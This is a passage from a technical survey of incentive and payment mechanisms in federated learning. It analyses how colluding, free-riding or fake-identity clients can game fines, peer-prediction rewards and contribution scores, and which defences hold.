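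The published formula for these bounds omits a factor of 1/ε that follows from the prescribed value of C. With that factor restored, halving ε, the tolerance for lies, doubles the part of the bound that comes from differences in clients' data. The prescribed C also becomes impractically large in a run of thousands of rounds, because once the training steps are small, it is multiplied by about 1.4 for each remaining round.

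In the experiments, Chakarov and colleagues used a constant C instead. They trained models on FeMNIST, on the tweets, and on predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays, each time with two honest clients and one that exaggerated its updates. A large enough C made exaggeration unprofitable on all three tasks, although on the tweets it brought little benefit even without fines. The fines also worked when the server took a median of the updates or used Federated Averaging.

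### What four clients can do together

Dorner and colleagues concede that they have not shown that their scheme resists collusion. They expect it to deter small coalitions, but a larger coalition can shift the mean towards its own reports, which lowers the fine on each member.

Suppose ten clients would all send the same report if they were honest, and each is fined the squared distance between its report and the mean of the other nine. (Dorner and colleagues include the client's own report in the mean, which only multiplies every fine by 0.81.) A client that alone shifts its report by d pays d². If four clients shift by d together, three of the nine reports each of them is compared with are also shifted, which moves the mean by d/3. Each of the four is then 2d/3 from the mean and pays 0.44d². An honest client is compared with nine reports of which four are shifted, so it is 4d/9 from the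 mean and pays 0.20d².

| Clients shifting by d | Fine on each of them | Fine on each honest client | What each shifting client pays after the server shares out the fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00d² | 0.01d² | 0.99d² |
| 2 | 0.79d² | 0.05d² | 0.66d² |
| 4 | 0.44d² | 0.20d² | 0.16d² |
| 5 | 0.31d² | 0.31d² | 0 |
| 6 | 0.20d² | 0.44d² | −0.11d² |

Sharing out the fines compensates the honest clients as long as they are in the majority, but it also increases the coalition's discount relative to a lone client. Four colluding clients that each shift their updates by d move the overall mean by 0.4d, at a total cost of 0.66d². A lone client would have to shift by 4d to move the mean as far, and would pay 15.8d². A coalition of six makes a profit at the honest clients' expense.

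Whether a coalition gains overall depends on how much its members value the damage. In the competitors' game, suppose k clients shift together and tell one another the size of the shift, so that they can all subtract it. The same arithmetic as before shows that they profit unless

C > k² / (N(N − 2k))

With ten clients, C must be above 0.0125 to deter one liar, 0.067 to deter two and 0.8 to deter four, and no value of C deters five. So a pair can profit if the server sets C only slightly above the level that deters a single liar.

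The fine on length withstands collusion better. If four of ten otherwise identical clients scale up their updates together, each still pays two thirds of what it would have paid for doing so alone. However, a client can avoid the fine by using fake identities. If it triples its update, it pays a large fine, but if it registers three times and sends its honest update each time, it has nearly the same influence on the model and looks like three ordinary clients.

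### Medians and trimmed means

The obvious repair is to measure each client's distance from the median of the other nine reports instead of their mean, because a few clients can't move the median. If four clients shift, the median stays at the honest value, so each of the four pays d² and the honest clients pay nothing. If five shift, five of the other nine reports differ from each client's own, so all ten clients pay d². If six shift, they pay nothing and each honest client pays d².

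A trimmed mean discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest. If the server drops two at each end, a coalition of three can move the result, in this case by d/5.

Honest reports vary in practice, so even a colluding minority can shift the median somewhat. If four of ten clients report very high values, the median of all ten lands between the two highest honest reports, and the coalition can't push it any further. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, describe the same contrast for vectors. One client can move a mean anywhere, but no colluding minority can do this to the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports.

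For a single number, the median is even group-strategyproof if each client only wants the result to be close to its own target. This fails for updates with many parameters. El-Mhamdi and colleagues found cases in which one client's misreport brings the geometric median closer to its target by an arbitrarily large factor, although such cases are unlikely when many clients' reports come independently from one distribution.

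Combining updates by median does not remove the motive for sabotage either. When Dorner and colleagues had the server do this, clients could do as much damage as before by adding more noise. Fines based on the distance from the median still deterred them.

When honest clients hold different data, any training method can tolerate fewer dishonest clients. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, proved that no method can guarantee a good model once the dishonest share reaches 1/(2 + B²), where B measures how quickly the differences between honest clients' gradients grow as the average gradient gets larger. The limit is one half if B is zero and 40% if B² is 0.5. The theorem is about training, but fines also depend on an estimate of the honest average that dishonest clients can't move.

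A server can reduce the differences between updates by averaging them in small groups before taking the median. According to *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026), averaging in pairs can lower the share of dishonest updates the server tolerates from a half to a quarter, because in the worst case each dishonest update corrupts a different pair.

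Small federations reach these limits quickly. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict engine failures from simulated data held by four clients. When two of them colluded, the median and the trimmed mean failed as completely as plain averaging. Only Krum, a rule that picks the single update closest to its neighbours, still worked. But Krum needs at least five clients to tolerate even one attacker (Malkani, 2026, *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*), so its success here may not carry over to other attacks.

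### What honest clients with unusual data pay

An honest client whose data put its report at a distance u from everyone else's pays the same as a client that lied by shifting its report by u. The four clients with one parameter are an example. When training settles, their updates average to zero, so an update's distance from the mean equals its length, and both schemes charge the same amounts. Negative figures are payments received.

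| Client | Value of x it prefers | Payment per round if all are honest | Payment per round if client 1 triples its updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.3C | 17.8C |
| 2 | 1 | −9.3C | −24.3C |
| 3 | 2 | 17.3C | 29.8C |
| 4 | 0.5 | −6.7C | −23.3C |

The scheme does discourage client 1 from cheating, since cheating takes it from receiving a little to paying a lot. But client 3 pays the others in every round even if nobody cheats. When client 1 cheats, client 3 is the victim and still pays the most, because the model has moved away from client 3's data, which makes its honest updates larger.

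Dorner and colleagues recognise the problem. Fines on honest clients average out to zero in their theory because all clients draw their data in the same way and can't predict whether they will be outliers. A client that expects to be an outlier may stay out, even though its data may be the most useful to the model. They recommend keeping C as low as possible and applying the scheme only to firms, but a low C makes collusion profitable.

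Medians do not help unusual clients either. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) gives an example in which half the data belong to one class, a quarter to a second, and so on. Median-type rules then always select an update from one of the two largest classes, and the model never learns the other classes. In some simple settings, such rules fail to reach the best model even when every client is honest.

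Malkani tested these rules on real medical data from federations of four to six hospitals or regions. When institutions were not weighted by size, median-type rules gave the least influence to whichever one sent the most unusual updates. In the heart-disease data this was the smallest hospital, with 6% of the patients, but in the cancer data it tended to be the larger institutions. Weighting by size created a different problem in the skin-cancer data, where one centre held 53% of the images and the weighted median therefore reproduced its update.

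A fine measured from such a median would fall on the same institutions, and driving one away can lower the model's accuracy. In the skin-cancer federation, losing the largest centre's honest data lowered accuracy by 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points under the rules that ignore size. When that centre stayed and attacked the model instead, the attack lowered accuracy by only another 2.3 to 3.8 points.

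## Rewarding clients for agreeing with one another

A server can fine clients for unusual updates, but it can also pay them when their reports agree, without knowing the right answer. This method, called peer prediction, was developed for jobs such as grading essays or labelling images, where checking every answer would cost too much. It suits federated learning because it needs no labelled test data and little computing. Two honest clients who study the same question tend to reach the same answer, so agreement is evidence of work. That evidence is weaker if clients have an easier way to agree.

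### Agreement beyond chance

Paying for every match would not work, because clients who always answered "1" would match every time without looking at the question. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, built on a 2013 rule by Dasgupta and Ghosh that subtracts the matches expected by chance. For two clients it works as follows:

1. The server gives each client several tasks, with at least one in common. A task is a question with a fixed set of answers, such as which digit an image shows.
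2. Without telling the clients, the server marks one or more of the shared tasks as bonus tasks. The others are penalty tasks.
3. On a bonus task, the server compares the two answers and scores 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
4. The server then takes one client's answer to one penalty task and the other client's answer to a different penalty task, scores them in the same way, and subtracts the result.

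Suppose client 1 answers tasks A and B, and client 2 answers B, C and D. Both answer 1 on the bonus task B, so each scores 1. Client 1 answers 0 on A, while client 2 answers 0 on C and 1 on D, so their answers in the penalty comparison match half the time. Each client earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 on average. If both had answered 1 on every task, each would have earned 1 − 1 = 0.

*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* describes two ways of finding tasks in federated learning. In the first, each client uses its newly trained model to label a set of public images, which don't need to come with correct labels. In the second, every parameter of the model is a task, and the answer is whether the client's update raises or lowers it. A model with a million parameters then provides a million tasks in each round, without any public data.

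### Correlated Agreement and flipped labels

Paying only for exact matches encourages misreporting when some answers are close to one another, as adjacent grades are. If one grader gives an essay 1 out of 5, another is more likely than usual to give it a 1 or a 2. Both graders then earn more by agreeing to report 1 whenever they think 1 or 2. Shnayder and colleagues looked for this problem in 325,523 peer assessments from online courses. Only about a third of the questions with three possible grades were free of it, and none of the questions with more grades were.

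Their solution is the Correlated Agreement rule. For each pair of answers a and b, the server works out

Δ(a, b) = P(client 1 sees a and client 2 sees b) − P(client 1 sees a) × P(client 2 sees b)

and scores the pair 1 if Δ(a, b) is above zero and 0 otherwise. The server thus treats a 1 and a 2 as a match if they occur together more often than chance would predict, so the graders gain nothing by merging them. Shnayder and colleagues proved that no pair of strategies pays more on average than honesty, and that a client who ignores the questions earns zero. *Incentives for Federated Learning*, a 2020 paper, was an early attempt to score federated clients in this way.

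The rule gives clients the same reward whether they all answer honestly or all swap the labels. Suppose two clients are always right and the two labels are equally common. Whether both are honest or both swap the labels, they match on every bonus task and on half the penalty comparisons, so each earns 0.5.

A single client can also sometimes swap its reports without being penalized, because in practice the server does not know Δ and has to estimate it from the reports. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* gives an example in which client 1 honestly reports 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and client 2 reports the opposite each time. The server infers that a 0 from one client goes with a 1 from the other, so it scores every disagreement as a match and both clients earn 0.5. With the true Δ, they would have earned −0.5. In a test of this attack, one client reversed the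 signs of its updates and kept its full reward while the shared model got worse.

### Paying only for identical answers

Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement (KFCA) removes the need for the estimate. It scores 1 if two answers are identical and 0 if they aren't, so a client that swaps labels while the others are honest loses money. Shnayder and colleagues had started from this rule and identified the condition under which it works. When one client sees a label, the other must become more likely to see the same label and less likely to see any other.

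With yes-or-no questions, the condition only requires each client to be right more than half the time, so the direction of a parameter's update makes a convenient task. Clients start each round from the same model and try to reduce the same kind of error, so they should usually agree on which way to move a parameter. Differences between their data weaken this agreement but seldom reverse it. However, if two clients have no classes in common, their rewards can fall to zero even though both are honest. KFCA also takes less computation than Correlated Agreement, because the server compares each client with a few others instead of making an estimate for every pair.

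If every client calls cats dogs and dogs cats, they all still earn as much as if they had been honest. No rule based only on the reports can prevent this. Song, Rolandi and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction*, found the same problem with numerical reports. They studied payments to landowners for carbon stored in soil, where several models estimate the carbon and earn rewards for predicting one another's estimates. A landowner can dry the soil before the measurement, which makes most of the models overestimate the carbon. If drying shifts every estimate by the same amount, the rewards don't change, and the manipulation can't be distinguished from a real increase in carbon.

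KFCA relies on an honest majority to close the loophole. Suppose clients are right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions with equally common answers. Two honest clients paired together each earn 0.18 per task on average, and so do two clients who both swap their answers. When an honest client is paired with a swapper, each earns −0.18. If a share λ of clients swap, an honest client earns 0.18 × (1 − 2λ) on average and a swapper earns the negative of that, so honest clients do better as long as swappers make up less than half.

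### What the tests covered

The first test of KFCA compared its rewards with exact Shapley values. Ten clients trained a small network on MNIST under five conditions: similar data, different mixes of digits, different amounts of data, wrong labels and noisy images. KFCA's rewards were closer to the Shapley values on average than those of Correlated Agreement, and took far less time to compute. The clients were paired, and each pair drew its images from the same fifth of the dataset, so its two members probably made some of the same mistakes. No client cheated, so the test measured only whether KFCA ranks honest clients of different quality sensibly.

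The designers also used KFCA on a production line that checks circuit boards for missing components. Five clients trained a model on 672 images, and the server rewarded them by comparing the directions of their updates. One client with poor data received less than the other four, which received similar amounts. This shows that the method can run in a factory, but the trial was small, and again nobody tried to cheat.

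The largest test fine-tuned language models in four domains: general language, finance, medicine and code. Clients trained adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to a frozen model. Each domain had 20 clients, except code, which had 10, and two clients took part in each of ten rounds. The data were split evenly and at random. The condition on signals held in every domain and every round.

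| What the client sent | Average reward |
|---|---|
| An honest update | 0.21 to 0.45, depending on the domain |
| An honest update with a quarter of the answers replaced at random | About half the honest reward |
| Its own update from a few rounds earlier | Less than the honest reward, and lower the older the update |
| Zeros or random numbers | About 0 |
| An honest update with every sign reversed | −0.37 to −0.46 |

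No attack earned a higher reward than honest behavior. But the experimenters scored each attacker only against an honest client from the same round, never against another attacker, and a coalition can gain only when its members are scored against each other.

### A coalition with a script

Suppose some clients skip training and report answers from a shared random list, which has one answer for each task. They can each generate the same list by running the same random-number generator with the same seed. For the version of KFCA that uses updates, the list would contain "up" or "down" for each parameter.

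With honest clients who are right 80% of the time, each pairing pays as follows:

- **Two honest clients** are both right on 64% of bonus tasks and both wrong on 4%, so they match on 68%. They match on half the penalty comparisons, and each earns 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18.
- **Two script readers** match on every bonus task. Their answers to different tasks are unrelated, so they match on half the penalty comparisons, and each earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.
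- **An honest client and a script reader** match half the time on both kinds of task, so each earns 0.

If the server pairs clients at random and a share s of them read the script, then on average each client who reads it earns 0.5s and each honest client earns 0.18(1 − s).

| Share of clients reading the script | Reader's average pay per task | Honest client's average pay per task |
|---|---|---|
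| 10% | 0.050 | 0.162 |
| 20% | 0.100 | 0.144 |
| 26.5% | 0.132 | 0.132 |
| 36% | 0.180 | 0.115 |
| 45% | 0.225 | 0.099 |

Once readers exceed about 27% of clients, they earn more than honest clients. Readers then have no incentive to resume training, and honest clients have a reason to ask for the script. At 36%, readers also earn as much as they would if every client were honest. These thresholds exclude the cost of training, which readers avoid. If training costs the equivalent of 0.05 per task, the thresholds fall to 19% and 26%.

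The threshold depends on how much honest clients agree. If two honest clients earn h, readers earn more than honest clients once their share exceeds h / (h + 0.5). This threshold reaches one half only if honest clients are never wrong, and it is below 4% when their accuracy is 60%. For the language-model adapters, where honest clients earned 0.21 to 0.45, it would be between 30% and 47%.

Unequal data make the script much more attractive. In an MNIST experiment with five clients whose mixes of digits differed sharply, honest clients earned only 0.039 per task under KFCA. If honest clients earned that little in a large federation, clients reading from the script would earn more than them once the readers made up about 7% of clients. Among five clients, two readers would each earn 0.125, more than three times what they would earn if everyone were honest, because one of the four clients each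 is compared with uses the same script. One party could control all the readers through fake identities.

### What the 50% result covers

*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* says that honest work earns the most "as long as fewer than 50% of clients deviate", but its appendices support a narrower claim.

One proof shows that an honest client's average pay stays above zero if fewer than half the clients are malicious, meaning that they train properly and then report the opposite of what they found. The proof does not compare that pay with what the attackers earn. An honest client's average pay would also stay above zero if almost any share of the clients read their reports from a shared script. If 90% did so, an honest client would earn 0.018, while a client using the script would earn 0.45.

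Another proof compares colluding and honest clients, but only when the colluders train and then all apply the same relabelling to their real answers. These colluders agree with one another no more often than honest clients do, because each still makes its own mistakes. They gain no advantage from being paired together, so the larger group earns more and the 50% figure is correct for this attack.

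Both proofs assume that clients' signals are independent given the true answer, so that clients agree only because they have learned something about the truth. The paper also assumes that clients who do no training give answers that are independent of the truth and of other clients' reports. Script readers' answers are independent of the truth but identical to one another's, which violates the second assumption, so the 50% result does not apply to them.

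KFCA's problem also occurs in a different peer-prediction rule, which calculates pay from tables of how often each pair of answers occurs, as Frongillo (2026) found in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*. In his example, two clients answer four yes-or-no tasks and always see the right answer. If they are honest, each earns an average of 1/4. If they ignore the tasks and both report high, low, high, low, each earns 1. Honesty is still a client's best choice if the others apply one fixed rule to every task, but a script is not such a rule, because it gives different answers to tasks that look the same. Other recent theory, such as *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026), still assumes that strategies stay fixed across tasks.

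*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) made a more general argument ten years earlier. People who grade essays can easily see the length and the spelling mistakes, and can coordinate on those instead of reading. Gao and colleagues proved that for any rule that uses only the reports and doesn't require the server to know how the signals are distributed, there are situations in which everyone earns more by reporting a shared signal that takes no effort to observe than by working. It is less clear whether people find such schemes in practice. They cite several experiments in which participants reported truthfully and one in which participants colluded on uninformative answers. Clients that run software could coordinate more easily, since a script needs only one shared number.

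### What random pairing and secrecy can repair

Random pairing stops colluding clients from arranging to be compared only with each other, which would earn them 0.5 on every task. This limits what a small group can earn, but it does not remove the threshold, since the calculations above already assume random pairing.

Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Federated Learning with Blockchain and Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, designed a system that takes the pairing out of the server's hands. It runs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep, and has eight steps:

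1. Clients register, and may have to put down a deposit.
2. They train their models.
3. They produce their answers, either labels for public images or simplified parameters.
4. Each client publishes a hash of its answers and a secret random number. A hash is a short fingerprint from which nobody can work out the contents.
5. A random-number service picks two clients.
6. Those clients reveal their answers, and the system checks them against the fingerprints.
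7. A program on the blockchain picks random tasks and calculates the scores.
8. The program pays the clients.

Publishing the fingerprints first prevents a lazy client from copying the others' answers. It does not stop a script, because the members share their list before anyone publishes anything. The design is an untested concept. Witt and colleagues acknowledge that Correlated Agreement is too demanding to run this way, and leave open who should combine the updates. KFCA needs much less computation, and its designers have written a trial version of the payment program.

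A server could also look for clients who agree suspiciously often, but readers can respond by changing some answers at random. If each changes a tenth of them, two readers match 82% of the time and earn 0.32, still well above the 0.18 that honest clients earn. If the server refuses to pay for more agreement than honest clients show, readers can change a fifth of their answers and earn 0.18 from each other. The threshold then returns to one half, if we ignore the training costs that readers save.

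Hiding which task is which would be more effective. Shnayder and colleagues showed that if each client receives the tasks in its own random order, a client earns no more on average by varying how it answers from task to task than by using the same mixture of answers on every task. Two clients reading from a shared list of answers could no longer line them up, and would match only by chance. This works only if clients cannot recognise the tasks, and in federated learning they usually can. Parameters have fixed positions because the server has to average them. Clients can also recognise images, and Gao and colleagues point out that they can hash an item's description and use the result as a shared random answer. The server could send each client a slightly altered copy of every image, which would defeat an exact hash but perhaps not a cruder signal, such as whether the image is mostly dark.

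Some researchers have designed peer-prediction rules to resist signals that take little effort to obtain. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) describes one that assumes agents who make an effort can also see whatever lazy agents see. That assumption is plausible when the signal is spelling mistakes, but honest clients cannot see a secret script that colluding clients share.

### Adding tasks with known answers

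If all the clients collude and can pay one another, no payment rule based only on their reports can work. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) explains that such a coalition will choose whichever reports pay the most, whether or not they are true. The server then needs information that the coalition does not control.

The server could mix in a few tasks whose answers it already knows. On such a task, an honest client with 80% accuracy earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 on average, because it matches the known answer 80% of the time and would match half the time by chance. A client that reads its answers from a script earns nothing on average. The clients must not be able to tell which tasks these are, or they would work only on those.

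Gao and colleagues found that a server with known answers does better to stop paying for agreement, and instead pay a fixed amount for every unchecked task and reward accuracy only on the checked ones. A client's pay then does not depend on what the others report, so a coalition cannot raise it by coordinating. If training costs the equivalent of 0.03 per task, checking slightly more than one task in ten is enough for the extra pay from honest work to cover its cost, however many clients collude. If the server keeps paying for agreement on the unchecked tasks, it has to check more than 56% of tasks before a federation of honest clients earns more than a federation of script readers. Gao and colleagues also proved that, under natural conditions, adding peer prediction never reduced the number of checks needed for any of the mechanisms they examined.

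In federated learning, this remedy works for the version that uses public images, since somebody can label a few of them correctly. It is poorly suited to the version that uses updates, because nobody knows in advance which way each parameter should move. The server would have to train on its own trusted data or test whether an update improves the model.

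## Testing each client's contribution on the server

Paying clients for agreeing with each other fails when enough of them coordinate what they submit, so many schemes have the server test the updates instead. The server can evaluate each update on data with known answers, or compare it with the combined update, and turn the result into a contribution score. This reduces a coalition's influence, but the server needs test data or access to each client's update, and it may have neither.

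### What the server needs for each score

The simplest check scores each client's updated model by its accuracy or loss on labelled examples that the server has held back. Leave-one-out scoring compares the combined model with the one the server would get without that client's update. A Shapley estimate repeats this comparison for every possible group of clients, usually by recombining the updates from a single round. Similarity scoring needs no test data. It compares the direction of a client's update with that of the combined update, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

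| Score | Labelled test data | Individual updates | Models to test per round with ten clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy or loss of each client's model | Needed | Needed | 10 |
| Leave-one-out | Needed | Needed | 11 |
| Shapley estimate | Needed | Needed | 1,024 |
| Similarity to the combined update | Not needed | Needed | 0 |

Exact Shapley values are harder still, because clients have to retrain for every group. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025) points out that a client can misreport its data during those extra runs to raise its score.

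These methods can disagree even when nobody cheats. In *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) divided CIFAR-10 evenly among five clients and replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of their labels with random ones. The similarity scores fell steadily from 0.215 for clean data to 0.173 for fully random labels. The Shapley estimates, in the same order, were 0.203, 0.193, 0.197, 0.218 and 0.189, so the client with 75% random labels scored highest. The differences were within the variation between runs.

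Scoring clients by similarity also has faults. When the five clients held different amounts of data, the one with 51% of the images received 56% of the similarity score, while the Shapley estimates rated all five about equally. When the server combined updates with Krum, the two clients with the noisiest labels received the highest similarity scores. *Secure-CHG* (2026) adds that similarity scoring penalises clients with rare data, because their honest updates point away from the others.

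### Forged updates that score well

*ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, USENIX Security 2024) presented the first attack aimed at these scores. The attacker uses recent shared models to predict the next change to the model, then submits the prediction as its own update. Each shared model reflects what all the clients have learned, so an update close to the next change looks valuable whatever data its sender holds. The attacker doesn't need to see the other clients' updates or the server's test data.

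Xu and colleagues tested five scoring methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. By default there were ten clients, and the attacker was the one that scored lowest when all were honest. The table gives results for four of the methods on CIFAR-10, where clients held between 731 and 7,265 images. Each score is a share of the total, so the average is 0.1.

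| Scoring method | Attacker's score if honest | With the forged updates | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedSV (Shapley estimate) | −0.024 | 0.137 | Last to second |
| Leave-one-out | −0.136 | 0.174 | Last to second |
| CFFL (accuracy of the client's model) | 0.086 | 0.106 | Last to second |
| RFFL (cosine similarity) | 0.045 | 0.196 | Last to first |

If the server divided a fixed budget according to RFFL score, the attacker's share would rise from 4.5% to 19.6%. The attack also worked on the fifth method, GDR, which uses cosine similarity to approximate the Shapley value. With 10, 20 or 50 clients, the attacker ranked first in 14 of 18 settings under CFFL and RFFL.

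The shared model's accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the best alternative, and sometimes improved, because the forged updates replaced honest ones based on poor data. Monitoring accuracy would therefore not reveal the attack. Forging an update for CIFAR-10 took 0.004 seconds, compared with 1.10 seconds for training. The attacker gets its score from the other clients' work, so if every client did this, the model would not be trained on any new data.

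Xu and colleagues also tried six countermeasures, one of which was random guessing. They told the server how many attackers to look for.

- Multi-Krum flags the updates furthest from the others.
- Trimmed-Mean flags the clients that most often send extreme values.
- FABA flags the update furthest from the mean.
- Sniper flags updates outside the largest group of mutually close ones.
- FoolsGold flags clients whose updates over time are too similar to one another.

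Random guessing found the attacker 10% of the time. FoolsGold never found it, and the other four methods found it in at most two of the 60 rounds. All five methods flag updates that are unusually far from or close to the rest, and the forged update is neither. A server that had to exclude a client based on these methods would nearly always have excluded an honest one.

The tests provide less evidence about coalitions. The experimenters raised the share of attackers to 30% only for RFFL, where the attackers' combined score was always higher than it would have been with honest updates. Similarity scores are also vulnerable to groups that send identical updates. Suppose ten clients send updates of equal length, and any two honest updates have a cosine similarity of 0.3. Three clients agree to send the same random update. An update's similarity to the total is proportional to the sum of its similarities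 to all ten updates, including itself. That sum is 3 for each colluding client and 1 + 6 × 0.3 = 2.8 for each honest one, so the colluders score highest without training or predicting anything.

### Defences since 2024

Pejo and colleagues later showed that a client can also optimise its update directly against the server's test. On the ADULT census dataset, this raised the attacker's Shapley estimate to more than three times its honest level when five clients held similar data, and by 39% when the data was unequal. The attacker needed the whole test set to raise its own score, but only 1–3% of it to lower a chosen rival's.

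Both attacks assume that the cheating client sees the other updates before sending its own. Pejo and colleagues suggest it might run the server or eavesdrop with the network provider's help. If it runs the server, a proof that the scores were calculated correctly would not help, because the client cheats through its update.

Defences have mostly addressed simpler forms of free riding. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (2026) covers clients that train honestly at first and later send random numbers or recycled shared models. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) scores clients without test data. In its free-rider experiments, one in five clients duplicated a tiny dataset until it looked as large as the others'.

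*FRIDA* (2024) looks for traces of real training data in each update, using the same techniques that attackers use to extract private information. This tests more directly for what a forged update lacks, but it depends on the information leaks that privacy protections are meant to prevent. Researchers at Wilfrid Laurier University, who won a best-paper award in 2025 for another free-rider attack on contribution scores, still describe defences as future work.

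### Copied data and fake identities

A client can also raise its Shapley payment by registering more than once. Suppose two clients hold the same data, and a model trained on either copy, or on both, is worth 60. Whoever joins first adds 60 and the other adds nothing, so each receives 30. If one client registers twice with the same data, each of the three accounts receives 20, so that client gets 40, although the model is no better. A third account would raise the cheating client's total to 45.

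Splitting data between accounts can raise a client's payment, as copying it can. In *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) consider two clients whose data are valuable only together, like the two halves of a translation. If the pair is worth 60 and each client is paid its Shapley value, each receives 30. If one client splits its data between two accounts and all three accounts are essential, each account receives 20, so that client receives 40. Burnat and Davidson use this example to prove that no rule can pay every registered account its exact Shapley value and also make false registrations unprofitable in all cases.

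Copying is unprofitable under some other scoring rules. The Banzhaf value averages the value a client adds to every possible group of the other clients, weighting each group equally. With two identical clients, each adds 60 to the empty group and nothing to the group containing its twin, so each scores 30. With three identical accounts, each adds value to only one of four groups, the empty one, so its score halves to 15.

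| Rule | Payments with one account each | Payments if one client registers twice | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 30 and 30 | 40 and 20 | 60 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf | 30 and 30 | 30 and 15 | 45 |
| Banzhaf, scaled up to pay out 60 | 30 and 30 | 40 and 20 | 60 |
| Shapley, if the server knows who owns each account | 30 and 30 | 30 and 30 | 60 |

Under the Banzhaf rule, the cheating client gains nothing but still halves the other client's payment, so a competitor might cheat out of malice. The rule also drops the condition that scores add up to the total value. This is unavoidable if the server cannot tell who owns which account, because any rule that treats three identical accounts alike and pays out all 60 must give each 20.

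*Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proposes a "Robust Shapley value" that makes the same trade. It keeps the other three Shapley conditions but may pay out less than the full value. The survey *Data Pricing in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021) reports the same loss for a rule that lowers payments to clients with similar data. That rule would also penalise two honest clients that happened to hold the same records.

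The server can also charge a fee for each account. In the example, a second account earns an extra 10, so any fee above 10 would deter a client from opening one. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) combines a deposit for each identity with a reward for what the combined update adds, so a client can't increase that reward by splitting its update. Its proof that fake identities lose money treats the deposit as spent. If clients get their deposits back, only the cost of registering offsets the basic reward that each identity collects.

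Burnat and Davidson instead group near-identical examples and score each group. They simulated a market with eight sellers of 60 examples each, in which one seller made copies and spread them over several accounts. The cheating seller received 1.74 times its honest payment under the ordinary Shapley rule and 0.96 times with grouping. Grouping did not help when the seller split its data among three accounts without copying anything, and the seller still received about 1.6 times its honest payment unless the server knew who owned the accounts.

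The server also has to divide each group's payment among its accounts. In the example with two identical clients, all the data would form one group worth 60, and splitting that equally among the three accounts would again give the cheating client, which controls two of them, 40. Mistakenly grouping unrelated examples can be worse than not grouping at all. In one simulation with many such errors and equal shares, the cheating seller received 2.46 times what it would have earned without cheating.

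These results come from markets where the server can inspect the data. In federated learning it receives only updates, which differ somewhat between training runs on the same data. Hiding more information from the server makes fake identities more profitable. *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (2026) describes a design in which clients prove that their quality passes a threshold without revealing their scores, so the server cannot pay less to clients that barely pass. With 20 honest clients averaging a quality of 75, a fake client with a quality of 50 receives 4.8% of the rewards, compared with about 3% if the server has the scores.

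### Paying only for updates that pass a test

*A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (Commey, Sarpong and colleagues, 2025) uses test data to decide whether to pay each client. The server knows what share of clients are malicious but not which ones. It runs each submitted model on 200 private examples and pays the client 10 if the loss is below 2.5 and nothing otherwise. It averages only the models that pass. Taking part costs a client 2, so a client profits only if it passes more than 20% of the time. Models from honest clients nearly always pass, and models trained on wrong labels should nearly always fail.

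In the experiments, 100 clients trained for 40 rounds on MNIST or on FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing images. The malicious clients shifted every label by one, so that a 3 became a 4. With half the clients malicious, the final accuracies were as follows:

| How the server combined updates | MNIST | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 43.5% | 35.4% |
| Krum | 81.6% | 0.3% |
| Averaging only the models that passed | 96.7% | 80.7% |

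The server judges each model against the server's own data, so this rule does not need an honest majority, unlike fines based on the mean or payments for agreement. However, the experiments tested the filter rather than the incentive, because the malicious clients kept attacking however much they lost. The theorem applies only to clients that care only about pay. The reported total payout of about 31,200 equals the average honest profit multiplied by all 100 clients and 40 rounds, so it does not show what the attackers received.

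The payment rule also rewards free riding. Once the shared model is good enough to pass, a client can send it back unchanged and collect 10 without training, while an honest client nets 8. The test is so lenient that, in a ten-class task, a model that gives every class an equal probability passes with a cross-entropy loss of 2.30. The fixed payment also makes fake identities profitable. If registration is free, a client that trains once and submits the result under ten names nets 98. Ten colluding clients could also share one member's work.

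The test also covers only attacks that raise the loss. Commey and colleagues leave backdoors to future work and assume that the server follows the rules. In *CoSIFL* (Xie, Zhang and Yin, 2025), clients help test the shared model by checking it on their own private examples, and they can raise an alarm. The server pays them for accurate alarms as well as for data.

### Scoring clients whose updates the server cannot see

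Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the updates, so the server cannot compute any of the four kinds of score. A client knows more than the server because it can subtract its own update from the sum. *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) therefore has clients do the testing. Everyone receives the same test data, and each client can evaluate four models: the starting model, the combined model, the starting model plus the client's own update, and the combined model without that update.

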